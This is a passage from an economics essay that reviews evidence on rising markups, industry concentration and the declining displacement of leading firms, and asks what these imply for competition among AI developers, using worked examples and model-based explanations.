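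Many studies assume that all firms in a broad sector have the same elasticity in a given year, so they attribute any difference in how much two of these firms spend on the input to markups. But the firms may also differ because one uses more machinery or has supply contracts it cannot quickly change. An employer that can hold wages down also spends less on labour for the same output, so its power over workers appears in the formula as power over customers.

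One way to expose such errors is to calculate a firm's markup separately from two variable inputs. The results should match, since the firm has only one price and one marginal cost. If materials give 1.25 and labour gives 1.50, at least one of the assumptions is false. Fernald and colleagues report that, across several studies using the same data and estimation technique, the markup trend depended on which input the researchers treated as variable and how far they let elasticities differ between firms and years. Only some choices produced sharply rising markups.

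The method's results have varied widely from the beginning. Hall's first estimates, from industry-level data on value added, put markups between two and four. Later work on total output found much lower markups. Basu and Fernald, for example, put average profits at about 3% of sales for 1959 to 1989 and found close to constant returns to scale, which implies a markup of about 1.03 by the identity above.

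The review lists three recent studies that find no sharp rise in markups (Foster and co-authors, Traina, and Demirer). Foster and co-authors used census data, which cover private as well as listed companies, and estimated the elasticities directly. They found smaller increases than the 2020 article did. Benkard and colleagues suspect that applying such corrections to the full sample might remove the rise. That is plausible, but the corrections might overlap, and nobody knows yet whether the rise would disappear.

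### Better technology or weaker competition

Some economists accept these problems and still believe that market power grew. Baker and Scott Morton, who study competition policy, defended that view on the website ProMarket in 2024, before the replication dispute. They concede that long-term trends in markups are hard to measure precisely and that the evidence on concentration across markets is uninformative. But they read the literature as showing a substantial rise, perhaps smaller than the first studies found.

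They argue from theory that computers tend to raise fixed costs and lower marginal costs, so it would be incredible if markups had not risen. They also cite detailed studies of single industries, which do not depend on the production formula. These studies found harmful market power in airlines, brewing, hospitals, online advertising, search engines and other industries, though market power declined in steel.

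They were answering two reviews, one by Nathan Miller and one by Carl Shapiro and Ali Yurukoglu. Miller and Yurukoglu later co-wrote the replication comment. Miller's review covered six industries: packaged consumer goods, cement, wholesaling, steel, cars and airlines. In four of them, market power rose but prices did not, because new technology cut the firms' marginal costs and they kept the savings. Miller concluded that technology mattered more than weak enforcement of competition law.

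Baker and Scott Morton object that prices should be compared with what buyers would have paid under stronger competition. Suppose a firm's marginal cost falls from $10 to $8 while its price stays at $12. Its markup rises from 1.2 to 1.5, and no customer pays more than before. If rivals had forced the firm to keep its old markup, the price would have fallen to $9.60, so customers pay $2.40 more per unit than they would have. Baker and Scott Morton also point out that the studies behind Miller's view assume that firms were not quietly coordinating their prices, so those studies could not have detected such coordination.

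This part of the argument is about causes and remedies, and it does not settle how much markups have risen. The essay's point about entry is more useful for the prediction about AI. Baker and Scott Morton accept that a high markup can be a temporary reward for adopting a technology early. It becomes market power when the investment that cut costs also keeps newcomers out. An expensive training run could both earn a temporary reward and keep newcomers out, and a markup figure alone cannot show which effect is stronger.

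### Firms that use AI and firms that invent it

In this literature, the OECD study *Competition in the age of AI* comes closest to covering AI developers. Drawing on several sets of company-level data, it linked patenting AI to faster markup growth but found no significant rise in market power among users of older AI. Sales also tended to be more concentrated where fewer firms accounted for AI innovation. The evidence on generative AI is only descriptive, and it points to openings for smaller firms as well as advantages for firms that were already more capable. AI start-ups are numerous and well funded, but large incumbents often buy them.

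The link between patents and markups has at least two possible explanations besides patents raising markups. Profitable firms can afford more research, so high markups may lead to patents. The measurement problem is also severe in this sector. A software company that spends heavily on research and little on each additional sale will show a rising markup as it grows, even if it barely covers its costs.

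Martinez Cillero, Napolitano and colleagues (2025), in *M&As, Innovation and Superstar Firms*, followed 8,314 listed companies around the world from 2008 to 2020 and compared those that bought patent-holding firms with those that had not, or not yet. The purchases raised the buyers' markups by 2% on average, and by more among the biggest research spenders, American firms and high-tech manufacturers. The researchers think markups rose mainly because the acquired patents shielded buyers from competitors. On a markup of 1.30, a 2% rise adds about 0.03, which is small for any one company but about half of the rise that Benkard and colleagues found between the mid-1980s and 2016. This is stronger evidence than a simple correlation because the study follows the same firms before and after a purchase. However, it covers patents in general, and buying a rival's patents and training a better model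 are different ways to gain an advantage.

### The finding to carry into a forecast

Sales shifted towards high-markup firms, and markups grew at the top of the distribution, though by about half as much as first reported. Both findings are usable because they held up under a change of sample that nearly eliminated the rise in the average markup and reversed the trend within firms. The claims that markups rose across the economy and that leading firms steadily raised their own markups are too fragile to use, although the second would most support a forecast of growing leads.

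Put plainly, the surviving finding is that sales moved towards firms that spend little on producing each dollar's worth of output. The researchers gave every firm in a sector the same elasticity in a given year, so the "high-markup firms" within a sector are those with the highest sales relative to the cost of goods sold. Some probably had unusual power over their customers, and others probably had large fixed costs to recover. Part of the shift in the full sample was also between industries, which has no bearing on whether the leaders within one industry pull away. A rising top tenth also need not contain the same companies from year to year, just as the OECD's frontier did not.

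AI developers share some features with these firms. A developer pays for training once and can then sell the model to everyone, although each answer still uses computing power, so its marginal cost is further from zero than that of ordinary software. The older record therefore gives some reason to expect sales to move towards developers with large fixed costs and low costs per answer, but no reason to expect a developer's markup to grow because it is ahead. Falling prices for language models do not show that markups are falling, because markups rise if the cost of running the models falls faster than prices.

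The demand approach suits AI developers better than the production formula, which would be close to hopeless for a handful of young companies with fast-changing technology. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) applies the demand approach to American consumers, using card-payment records for 174 million people. About 2.9% of them were paying for at least one major AI service in April 2026, nearly always on a plan costing $30 a month or less. In the paper's model, consumers are very sensitive to price and care much more about having AI at all than about which provider they use. They also see the services as increasingly close substitutes, which limits how far any provider can raise its price.

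The evidence from Egan and colleagues is a better guide to AI developers' pricing power than anything in the forty-year record, though it covers consumer subscriptions and not the businesses that buy access to models in bulk. In their account, the limit on prices holds unless a developer gains pricing power by opening a much larger gap in quality, so evidence on markups cannot replace evidence on the quality gap.

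## Checking whether leading firms keep their positions

Sales moved towards high-markup firms after 1980, but the same firms may not have gained each year. Profits from one lead can fund the next only if the same company holds both. Predicting lasting concentration among AI developers therefore requires evidence that the leaders keep their positions, as well as evidence that they are large.

Researchers can calculate concentration from one year's sales, but to measure turnover they have to follow individual firms over time. A market can stay concentrated while one dominant firm quickly replaces another, as Autor, Dorn and colleagues point out in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020).

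### The largest firms' share of sales

Their study is a central source for the claim that American industries have become more concentrated. They used the U.S. Economic Census, which every five years collects the sales and payroll of every workplace in the sectors it covers. Their data run from 1982 to 2012 and cover six sectors with about 80% of American employment and output. They divided these sectors into 676 industries and calculated the largest firms' share of sales in each, counting a company that operates in three industries as three firms.

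Concentration rose in all six sectors. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2017), in *Concentrating on the Fall of the Labor Share*, a companion paper, give the average share of an industry's sales that went to its four largest firms:

| Sector | First year of data | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Retail trade | 15% (1982) | 30% |
| Wholesale trade | 22% (1982) | 28% |
| Manufacturing | 38% (1982) | 43% |
| Services | 11% (1982) | 15% |
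| Finance | 24% (1992) | 35% |
| Utilities and transport | 29% (1992) | 37% |

In finance, services and manufacturing, the largest firms' share of employment grew much more slowly than their share of sales. The researchers advise caution about finance, where sales are hard to define.

The census leaves out imports, which could make manufacturing look more concentrated than it is. To check, the researchers added imports and treated each of six groups of exporting countries as one firm. The trend in concentration hardly changed. But this check is weak, because counting all Chinese exporters as a single firm exaggerates concentration, and the exaggeration grows as imports grow.

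### The link to labour's share of income

The study attributes the falling share of income that goes to workers to the rise of "superstar firms", very productive companies that take a growing share of their industry's sales. In its model, a firm's labour share equals the output elasticity of labour divided by the firm's markup, so a firm with a high markup pays out a smaller share of its income in wages.

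If the elasticity is 0.66, a firm with a markup of 1.2 has a labour share of 55%, and a firm with a markup of 1.5 has a labour share of 44%. If the second firm's share of the industry's value added grows from 20% to 40%, the industry's labour share falls from 52.8% to 50.6%, even though neither firm has changed its prices or wages.

Between 1982 and 2012, payroll's share of value added in manufacturing fell by 16.1 percentage points, from about 41%. Shifts of business between surviving firms account for 13.2 of those points, and the fall in the share at the average surviving firm accounts for only 2.9. The effects of closures and new firms cancelled each other out.

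Labour's share also fell most where concentration rose most. In manufacturing, industries where the top-twenty share rose 10 points more over five years had a fall in labour share about 2.3 points larger. The relationship was negative in all six sectors. Autor and colleagues estimate that rising concentration accounts for about half of the fall in payroll relative to sales outside finance, but only a tenth of it in manufacturing. They call these estimates highly speculative.

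They also argue that superstar firms mostly won their sales by being better, since the industries that became more concentrated also had faster growth in productivity and patenting. These correlations are consistently positive but small. In manufacturing, growth in the top-four share has a correlation of 0.09 with growth in patents per worker and about 0.13 with growth in value added per worker. An industry's growing concentration is therefore very weak evidence that its leaders are unusually innovative.

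### National, local and product markets

National concentration can rise while customers gain choice. In a country of ten towns, each with a single grocer of the same size, each grocer has 10% of national sales and the top-four share is 40%. If a chain then opens in every town and takes 30% of the trade, it has 30% of national sales and each old grocer has 7%, so the national top-four share rises to 51%. In every town, however, the HHI falls from 10,000 to 5,800, because shoppers who had one grocer now have two.

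The economists Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg think this kind of expansion was common. According to *The Industrial Revolution in Services*, the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of their research, information technology and better management let firms deliver similar products in many places. Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg found rising concentration among the top firms only in services, wholesale and retail. Rossi-Hansberg also wrote *Diverging Trends in National and Local Concentration* (2021) with Sarte and Trachter.

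Critics raise a similar objection about products. An industry code can cover goods that no buyer would swap for each other, such as heart drugs and antibiotics. If a maker of one buys a maker of the other, the industry becomes more concentrated but no patient loses an option. Industry figures can also understate concentration, since the only maker of a drug with no substitute has a monopoly even in an industry with hundreds of firms.

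The size of the national rise is also in dispute. *No, Monopoly Has Not Grown* (Atkinson and Lage de Sousa, 2021) found that the average top-four share rose by only one point between 2002 and 2017, and that just 4% of American industries were highly concentrated. It was published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that opposes radical changes to competition law, but its figures come from the same census. The two studies cover different years, and Autor and colleagues gave more weight to industries with more sales, so both results could be right if concentration rose mainly in large industries.

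Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, found that concentration has risen persistently over the past century, with stronger increases in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s and in services, retail and wholesale afterwards. Because this rise began generations before 2000, the productivity divergence that followed cannot fully explain it.

The remaining finding is that the largest firms' share of national sales grew in many industries, but this doesn't mean that the typical customer had fewer sellers to choose from. Retail had the biggest increase in the table, and it is also where the objection about local markets is strongest. That objection doesn't apply to AI developers, which sell over the internet to whole countries at once, whereas a retail chain grows by opening in new towns. The objection about products does apply, because a developer's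 share of all AI use combines coding, conversation and other tasks, which may have different leaders.

### How often leaders lose their place

The census study measured persistence only in a side analysis of listed companies. Of the 500 largest American firms by sales in 2000, 66% had also been in the top 500 five years earlier, and by 2015 that share had risen to 82%. If the risk of leaving was the same in each of the five years, about 8% of these firms dropped out each year in the late 1990s and about 4% in the early 2010s. But a company can stay among the 500 largest while losing the lead in its own industry, so testing the prediction requires a measure of turnover within industries.

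*Declining Industrial Dynamism* (Bessen, Denk and colleagues, 2020) ranks the firms in each industry by sales and estimates the risk that a top-four firm will lose its place. *Declining Industrial Disruption*, their short summary of the research, presents this risk as the chance that a firm in the top four will no longer be there four years later. Quartz's *Startups aren't disrupting industries like they used to* describes a one-year version and adds that the researchers used six-digit industry codes, which are fairly narrow.

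The risk rose for several decades after 1970 and fell sharply after 2000. According to Michel's summary of the paper for SSTI, an organisation that promotes regional innovation, the researchers also counted how often lower-ranked firms jumped into the top four, and they repeated the exercise for the 100 largest firms. Both series turned at about the same time. Turnover among the 100 largest fell to levels last seen in the 1970s.

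If leading firms were about as secure in their positions in the 1970s as they are now, the 1980s and 1990s, when turnover was high, may be the exception. *How Software Stifles Competition and Innovation* (Bessen, 2023) attributes earlier waves of disruption to the personal computer and the internet. AI is also a new technology, so this record could be used to predict more turnover.

Concentration also affects the measure itself. A small change in sales can make the fourth- and fifth-largest firms swap places when their sales are almost equal, but not when the leaders have grown far larger than the fifth firm. Some of the fall in displacement may therefore reflect the wider size gaps that Autor and colleagues found, even if firms' sales fluctuated as much as before.

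### From a displacement rate to years at the top

Bessen's 2023 article reports a "four-year disruption rate" for banking, the chance that a top-four bank drops out of the top four within four years, of 14.9% in the 1990s and 10.1% in the 2010s. Reading these as yearly rates would wrongly imply that a leading bank stays in the top four for 7 to 10 years.

To convert them, let *h* be the yearly risk of dropping out. A bank that stays for four years has survived that risk four times, so

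1 − (1 − *h*)⁴ = 0.149

This gives a yearly risk of about 4.0%. With a constant risk, the average time to leaving is 1/*h*.

| | 1990s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of leaving the top four within four years | 14.9% | 10.1% |
| Implied risk per year | 4.0% | 2.6% |
| Average time in the top four | 25 years | 38 years |
| Time by which half would have left | 17 years | 26 years |

The calculation assumes that every leading bank faces the same risk of dropping off the list each year, regardless of its size or how long it has been there. That is probably wrong, since the fourth-largest bank is surely in more danger than the largest. The 38-year average is also much longer than the decade used to estimate the rate. Like life expectancy, it describes how long banks would stay on average if current conditions lasted, not how long any bank stayed.

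Four banks over ten years amount to 40 bank-years. If Bessen's rates describe a single list of four banks, they imply about 1.6 departures from it in the 1990s and 1.1 in the 2010s. That difference of half a bank is weak evidence of a trend, though the banking figures are useful for explaining the measure. The evidence across industries is much stronger, and there Bessen puts the rate of disruption at half its 2000 level.

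Banking also shows that low concentration doesn't guarantee turnover. The four largest American banks held 14% of the market in 1997 and 20% by 2023. Four equal firms with a combined share of 20% would add only 100 points to the HHI, yet by this estimate each would stay in the top four for decades on average.

### Leading firms' own software

Bessen and colleagues looked for changes at the leading firms that coincided with the fall in turnover. They found that the gap in intangible investment between the top firms and the next tier had grown enormously, especially in software that firms develop for their own use. The gaps in acquisitions, economies of scale, research spending and lobbying had not changed at the same time. Acquisitions by top-four firms had peaked in the mid-1990s, before turnover began to fall. The researchers conclude that software and other intangibles account for most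 of the fall in turnover, and that the relationship appears to be causal.

Accounts of the paper differ on whether research spending contributed to the decline. Michel lists it with software as a cause, while Quartz reports no significant link. The researchers' own summary is closer to Quartz's account.

Bessen's explanation is that such software lets large firms manage complexity that small ones cannot. Walmart's systems handle more than 100,000 items per store and adjust stock as demand changes. A startup with a better product may still struggle if it can't offer the same range. But this kind of software can also help a challenger displace leaders, as it did when Walmart overtook Sears and Kmart in the 1990s.

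The protection came from software that firms kept to themselves. An AI developer sells the use of its model to anyone, including rivals, but can keep its training methods and data private. If the precedent applies to AI developers, it applies to those methods and data.

Markups are a poor guide to whether leading firms keep their positions. Bessen and colleagues found that higher markups were associated with more displacement of leaders. Albrecht and Decker compared industries using other measures of dynamism, such as the rate at which new firms enter and the share of workers at fast-growing firms. They found that dynamism did not systematically fall where markups rose and, if anything, tended to rise slightly. An AI developer's high margins would therefore be weak evidence that its position is safe.

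### Growing apart with age

*Recent Changes in Firm Dynamics and the Nature of Rising Firm-Size Dispersion* (Kondziella, 2026) uses records from 1997 to 2017 of all private Swedish firms that ever employed anyone to study when firms diverge in size. In 1997, a firm at the 75th percentile of size had 7.4 times the sales of a firm at the 25th percentile. By 2017, the ratio was 12.2.

Nearly 90% of the increase in size differences came from growing differences between firms of the same age. Size differences did not grow among new or three-year-old firms, but they grew substantially among firms older than about five years. This pattern suggests an advantage that builds up over time. Higher barriers to entry fit the pattern poorly in Kondziella's model because they also increased the differences among young firms.

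In the version of the model that did fit, some firms are permanently more productive than others, and the gap between the two types has widened. The more productive firms expand faster every year, so size differences accumulate even though each firm's productivity advantage stays fixed. Similarly, an AI developer with a constant lead in quality could gain sales year after year.

However, the Swedish evidence concerns ordinary businesses. The median firm employed one person, and the measure compares the middle of the size ranking, not the top. The evidence supports the general idea that advantages accumulate but provides almost no information about the survival of market leaders.

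### The spread of large firms' inventions

Leading firms may keep their positions by surrounding their inventions with so many patents that nobody else can build on them. The economists Akcigit and Ates have suggested that such "patent thickets" slow the spread of knowledge, but *Mega Firms and New Technological Trajectories in the U.S.* (Braguinsky, Choi and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence against this.

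They looked for "novel patents", which combine two technological components that no earlier patent had combined. A 2006 Nike patent, for instance, was the first to combine wireless signalling with footwear and clothing. They then counted the later patents that used the same combination. These inventions are risky, and 42% of them had no follow-on patents within five years.

The largest firms' share of novel patents fell for almost two decades after 1980, began rising in 2001 and reached its highest level by the mid-2010s. Their novel patents drew more follow-on patents than other firms' novel patents did, but only after 2001. The proportion of follow-on patents that came from the inventing firm itself was similar for very large and smaller firms both before and after 2001, so the largest firms' advantage was not simply a result of building on their own ideas.

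This result weakens the claim that the largest firms keep their position by shutting others out of new technology, but only for knowledge that appears in patents. Patents mostly leave out in-house software and unwritten know-how. The result is also compatible with ideas circulating among a handful of leaders, because a follow-on patent from another very large firm counts the same as one from a small firm.

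Some patent evidence points the other way. Autor and colleagues found that where the share of patent citations arriving within five years fell by 10 points, concentration rose by an extra 3.3 points. Braguinsky and colleagues themselves found signs that the novel patents of smaller firms have spread more slowly since 2001. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compiled 105 studies of whether innovation is becoming less disruptive, covering science, patents, products and the displacement of firms. Most report a decline in disruptiveness, but some find rebounds in particular fields.

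### A model of firms that use AI

In *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, a draft from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) study how AI changes concentration in the industries that use it. They measure AI use by the share of job advertisements that ask for AI skills. Among 88 industries between 2010 and 2018, HHI rose about 30% more in those where this share grew one standard deviation faster, which is a typical difference between industries. Between 2019 and 2025, the relationship was close to zero.

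They explain the change with a model in which each firm can pay a fixed cost to adopt AI, and at first only the largest firms find it worthwhile. As AI becomes cheaper, those firms use more of it and gain market share, but smaller firms also start to adopt it and win some of that share back. In the model, the second effect becomes stronger than the first when about 15% of firms use AI. A Census Bureau survey put the US figure at about 18% around the end of 2025, so the researchers expect concentration to fall as AI spreads further.

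The turning point is less certain than it sounds. The model, which the researchers adjusted to match several American statistics, produces an adoption rate of 15.2%, almost exactly at the peak. They also note that survey estimates of AI adoption vary widely. The model cannot show whether the same firms keep their lead, because it compares states of the economy without following firms between them.

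None of this is evidence about AI developers. The model includes companies that produce AI, but they are numerous and identical, and new ones can enter as long as their profits cover the cost of entry. They all charge the same price, 50% above marginal cost. No producer can gain a lead, so the model assumes competition among AI developers rather than deriving it.

The forecast for firms that use AI depends partly on that assumption. In the model, if production costs stay the same, doubling the number of AI producers lowers the overall price of AI by about 29%. If only a few developers survived, AI would probably cost more and fewer small firms would adopt it.

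## Identifying what caused the divergence

Leading firms pulled away from the rest after 2000 and then stayed in the lead for longer. Several causes could explain both facts, and they have different implications for AI. If rivals became less able to copy the leaders, a forecaster should watch how fast followers reproduce a leading AI model. If the leaders gained more from expensive software, copying matters less than the cost of serving each customer. If the leaders were simply better managed, they could lose their advantage when staff leave. And if regulation protected weak firms from competition, the precedent has little bearing on an industry with few such rules.

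Economists have studied these causes mostly with models. They write equations for how firms invest and set prices, then calibrate the model by choosing values that make it reproduce a few facts about the economy. They then change one value and compare the result with what happened. A good match shows that a cause could have produced the facts, but other causes may match equally well.

### Slower copying

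Akcigit and Ates argue in *Slowing Business Dynamism and Productivity Growth in the United States* (2020) that know-how began to spread more slowly from leaders to followers. In the simplest version of their model, two firms compete to sell each product. The more productive firm undercuts the other and takes all the sales. If they are equally productive, competition pushes the price down to cost and neither makes a profit.

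Successful research moves a firm one step up. Firms level with their rivals do more research than followers, because they need only one success to take the lead, while followers need two. Leaders do none, because this version of the model caps the lead at one step. A follower can also catch up without research, for example when the leader's patent expires. The yearly rate of such catch-up, δ, represents diffusion.

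In a steady state, as many products gain a leader each year as lose one, so

share of products with a leader = 2x ÷ (2x + y + δ)

where x is the rate at which each level firm succeeds in research and y is the follower's rate. A fall in δ raises this share directly. It also raises x, because a lead is worth more when rivals are slow to copy it.

The table shows the model's solution for invented values, with a leader 20% more productive than its follower. Diffusion falls from 15% to 5% a year.

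| | Before the fall | Just after | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly rate at which one of two level firms pulls ahead (2x) | 10% | 16% | 16% |
| Yearly rate at which a follower catches up (y + δ) | 15.5% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Share of products with a leader | 39% | 39% | 71% |
| Average markup | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| Productivity growth per year | 1.1% | 1.8% | 0.9% |

Growth jumps at first because firms level with their rivals do more research. It then falls because only these firms push technology forward, and fewer products have them. Akcigit and Ates suggest that this sequence could explain why American productivity growth sped up from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s and then slowed. Growth could also end up higher than it began, depending on the parameter values chosen.

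They calibrated a richer version of the model, in which new firms enter and leaders can get further ahead, to firm entry, markups and output growth in the United States before 1980. Then they changed seven conditions one at a time, by amounts based on data, and compared the results with nine trends since 1980. Slower diffusion matched the direction of all nine trends. Weaker bargaining power for workers matched five, and a fall in the productivity of research matched three. Lower corporate taxes, bigger research subsidies, higher entry costs and lower interest rates each matched one or two. Because of these results, they give slower diffusion the dominant role, a conclusion they kept in *What Happened to U.S. Business Dynamism?* (2023).

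Matching all nine trends is weaker evidence than it sounds, because five of them (concentration, markups, profits, labour's share of income and the productivity gap) depend in the simple version on the share of products with a leader. Any cause that raises this share would therefore reproduce all five. The rise in average markups is itself in doubt. The comparison also left out software as a fixed cost, which is probably the strongest competing explanation.

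Anything that makes it harder for followers to catch up will look like a fall in the diffusion rate, δ. Akcigit and Ates accept a broader reading in which the cause is whatever protects leaders from their likely competitors.

Patent records provide more specific evidence. The 1% of firms with the largest patent stocks registered about 35% of new patents in the early 1980s and almost 50% three decades later. Their share of patent purchases rose from 30% to 55%. Around 2000, firms also began to cite their own earlier patents more often and to write longer, narrower claims, as one would expect if they were trying to protect existing products from competitors. Inventors who moved to established firms earned more than similar inventors who joined young firms, but they produced fewer patents, and those patents were cited less.

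The link between patents and market power is weak, however. Akcigit and Ates found that concentration and markups grew faster in industries where patents became more concentrated, but their regressions explain only about 6% of the variation in changes in concentration and under 1% of that in markup changes. Braguinsky and colleagues' evidence on novel patents is also hard to reconcile with the idea that leading firms keep knowledge from their rivals.

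Comparisons between industries also raise a problem for the theory. If slower copying raised markups and reduced the entry of new firms, industries where markups rose more should also have had larger declines in entry. Albrecht and Decker (2023), in *Markups and Business Dynamism across Industries*, did not find this pattern.

If slower copying did cause the divergence, a leading AI developer could stay ahead for as long as its methods were hard to reproduce. But it would also have less reason to extend its lead. In the richer version of the model, leaders experiment less when their rivals are discouraged.

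### Software as a fixed cost

A follower can fall behind even if nobody stops it from copying the leader. *Market Power and Innovation in the Intangible Economy* (De Ridder, 2024) attributes slower productivity growth, lower firm entry and higher markups to intangible inputs such as software, which raise a firm's fixed costs and lower its marginal cost.

In the model, each firm decides how far to cut its marginal cost with software. The cost of doing so is

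fixed cost = φ × wage × (s^−θ − 1)

where s is the fraction of the original marginal cost that remains, and θ sets how quickly further cuts become more expensive. The key term is φ, which is low for firms that use software well. A firm draws its φ at birth and keeps it.

Suppose customers spend $100 a year on a product that costs $1 per unit to make without software. An established firm has a φ of 50, with the wage and θ set at 1. By spending $25 on software, it can cut its unit cost by a third, to about 67 cents. If it charges about 89 cents, it sells 112.5 units, spends $75 making them, and breaks even after paying for the software. A newcomer that gains nothing from software breaks even at $1.

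In the standard version of this kind of model, a newcomer with a better product always wins. Here it wins only if

quality improvement > newcomer's break-even price ÷ established firm's break-even price

which in the example is 1.00 ÷ 0.89, or 1.125. A newcomer whose product is 10% better loses, because the established firm can undercut it by more than the improvement is worth. The improvement is then lost, because later innovators cannot build on a product that never reached the market.

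The transition starts when firms that are unusually good with software enter an economy where firms used to be similar. They have more to gain from research, take over products from less efficient firms and cut costs, so productivity growth rises. Later, start-ups find it harder to beat them, so entry falls. Research becomes concentrated in fewer firms, which makes it less effective. If the cost of research rises with the square of the number of innovations, four firms spending $1 million each produce twice as many innovations as one firm spending $4 million.

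De Ridder estimated the model separately on American listed companies and on all French firms:

| | United States | France |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs as a share of total costs | 13% (1979) to 23% (2015) | 9% (1994) to 14% (2016) |
| Change in long-run productivity growth, points per year | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Rise in markups, points | 14.6 | 5.6 |
| Fall in the entry rate, points | 4.6 | 1.1 |

The first row shows data and the others show the model's results. In the model's American case, productivity growth rises for eight years before it slows. Actual American productivity growth fell from a long-run average of 1.3% a year to under 0.5% between 2005 and 2018, so the model accounts for less than two fifths of the slowdown.

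American companies' research spending rose by 65% as a share of GDP over about 30 years while productivity growth fell. De Ridder's model fits this fact because firms in it spend more on research and get less growth from it. Slower copying explains it badly, since Akcigit and Ates's account, in which followers are discouraged and leaders relax, implies that firms should have spent less on research.

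Other evidence points the same way. Software grew from 3% of American corporate investment in 1980 to 18%. In a column for the research network CEPR, De Ridder reports that fixed costs are higher in services and ICT, and that they rise relative to variable costs when firms adopt large IT systems. Bessen and colleagues also linked in-house software to lower turnover.

The estimates are fragile, though. The 2019 version of the paper, *Market power and innovation in the intangible economy*, put the fall in long-run French growth at 0.6 points, six times the later figure. De Ridder also derives fixed costs from the difference between a firm's markup and its profit margin, so any error in the disputed markup estimates carries over to the fixed costs. The growth result is more robust, since growth slows even more if markups are held constant in the model, because high markups encourage the efficient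 firms to do research. Albrecht and Decker's finding also counts against this model, in which markups rise as entry falls.

For AI, the rule about undercutting matters more than the size of these estimates. A developer could keep its customers against a better model if its cost per answer were low enough. A large training budget alone would not guarantee this, because a training run is a fixed cost, like De Ridder's software, but does not necessarily make each answer cheaper. The developer would also have to keep its cost advantage private. De Ridder's software benefits only the firm that uses it, because it is customised for that firm and rarely patented.

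### Better management

De Ridder's model doesn't explain why some firms are better with software, but the studies it builds on suggest that management is a cause. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen found that American-owned workplaces in Europe gained more from information technology than others, and that a workplace's gains increased after an American firm bought it. Schivardi and Schmitz found that poor management could explain why Italian firms adopted little information technology and gained little from what they did adopt.

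This evidence suggests that the advantage belongs to the organisation. A company can bring it to a workplace it buys, but a rival cannot get it just by buying the software. Changing how a company works is also expensive, which helps to explain why differences persist. The same evidence shows that a leader could lose its advantage if another company hired the people who know how to run things well.

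Management alone does not explain the timing well, because good and bad managers existed long before 2000. It explains the timing better in combination with software. If a well-run firm gets twice as much from each dollar of software as a badly run one, the difference matters little when both spend 1% of their sales on software, but a great deal when both spend 10%.

### Cheaper expansion into new products

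The cost of managing many products helps keep a productive firm from taking over a whole economy. In *A Theory of Falling Growth and Rising Rents* (2023), Aghion, Bergeaud, Boppart, Klenow and Li study what happens when firms become able to manage more product lines. De Ridder, who calls their model the closest to his own, summarises it as predicting that efficient firms first expand and cause a burst of growth. Average markups rise because sales move to these more profitable firms. Eventually the efficient firms mostly face each other, so they earn less from each innovation, and both research and growth decline.

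The rule behind this is limit pricing, in which a firm charges just little enough to keep its closest competitor out:

markup = quality advantage × (competitor's marginal cost ÷ own marginal cost)

Suppose each innovation makes a product 20% better, and marginal cost is 90 cents for efficient firms and $1 for ordinary firms. An efficient firm that displaces an ordinary one can charge a markup of 1.2 ÷ 0.9, or 1.33, and keeps 25% of its sales as profit before overheads. If it displaces another efficient firm, its markup is only 1.20 and it keeps 17%.

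An efficient innovator entering a random market can expect to keep about 23% of its sales as profit when efficient firms hold 20% of products, but about 18% when they hold 80%. An ordinary firm's expected share falls even more, from about 15% to 9%, because its markup against an efficient firm is only 1.08. Every firm therefore has less reason to innovate, even though its own costs haven't changed.

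This account fits Benkard and colleagues' finding, in the fuller data, that sales shifted towards high-markup firms while markups within firms fell. It also fits the retail and service chains that Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg describe.

This explanation doesn't account well for rising research spending, because it predicts a long-run decline in that spending. It also has difficulty explaining the widening productivity gap, because the efficient firms had their advantage from the start. Their expansion can increase their share of sales without making them any more productive relative to other firms.

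If AI developers followed this path, the leaders would expand from conversation into coding, search and other uses, and their combined share of sales would rise. Their profit margins would then shrink as they competed with one another in every market. The industry could therefore be very concentrated without any one developer having a safe or growing lead.

### Regulation and weak competition

The OECD researchers found that the MFP gap widened much more in industries where governments had done least to open markets to competition. They calculated that if retail trade and professional services had reformed as quickly as telecommunications, where reform had gone furthest, the average increase in the gap might have been up to 50% smaller.

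The calculation can be sketched as

widening with more reform = actual widening − b × (reform in telecoms − reform in the industry)

where b is how much less the gap widened, across industries, for each extra unit of reform. Suppose that b is 8 percentage points and that professional services had one unit of reform against four in telecoms. If their gap actually widened by 48%, it would have widened by 48 − (8 × 3), or 24%, with reform at the telecoms pace. These inputs are invented to give the 50% of the OECD's upper estimate.

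The researchers think this may understate the full effect of regulation, because many other industries buy these sectors' services. But b comes from comparing industries, and telecoms differed from law firms and shops in more than regulation. Mobile phones and the internet transformed telecoms during the same years, which probably also drew in new competitors.

Studies of other countries offer some support. Akcigit and Ates review one in which political connections protected established firms in Italy, and another in which unequal access to credit did so in Turkey. The evidence from the United States is mixed. Bessen argued in 2016 that lobbying had played a large part in rising profits after 2000, but his later work with colleagues on turnover did not point to lobbying. In Akcigit and Ates's comparison, higher entry costs matched only two of the nine trends, the fall in entry and the fall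 in young firms' share of employment.

Regulation explains the divergence least well in data services, where the gap grew fastest, because that industry was not known for strict rules on who could open a business. Manufacturing firms also diverged, although many of them face foreign competition.

Even where regulation does explain the gap, it works by sheltering weak firms. A leading AI developer would instead need rules that protect it from newcomers, such as licensing requirements that it could easily meet and they could not.

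### Telling the causes apart

The fall in the catch-up rate is not enough to show that slower copying caused the divergence, because other changes could also lower the rate. In De Ridder's model, followers do worse over time because more of their innovations fail against firms that can undercut them. The rate would also fall if regulation let unproductive firms survive.

All three formal models can produce a burst of growth before the slowdown, so the burst does not help distinguish the explanations either. The rise in research spending favours De Ridder's account over the other two, but not decisively, because his model has research concentrating in fewer firms, whereas Lashkari and Pearce found that research spending rose among followers too.

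Demography, rather than technology or competition, may explain some of the facts. Peters and Walsh built a model in which slower population growth since the 1980s accounts for a substantial share of the fall in entry and the increase in firm size in the United States, but for little of the rise in markups. Any part of the record that came from demography is not evidence about AI developers.

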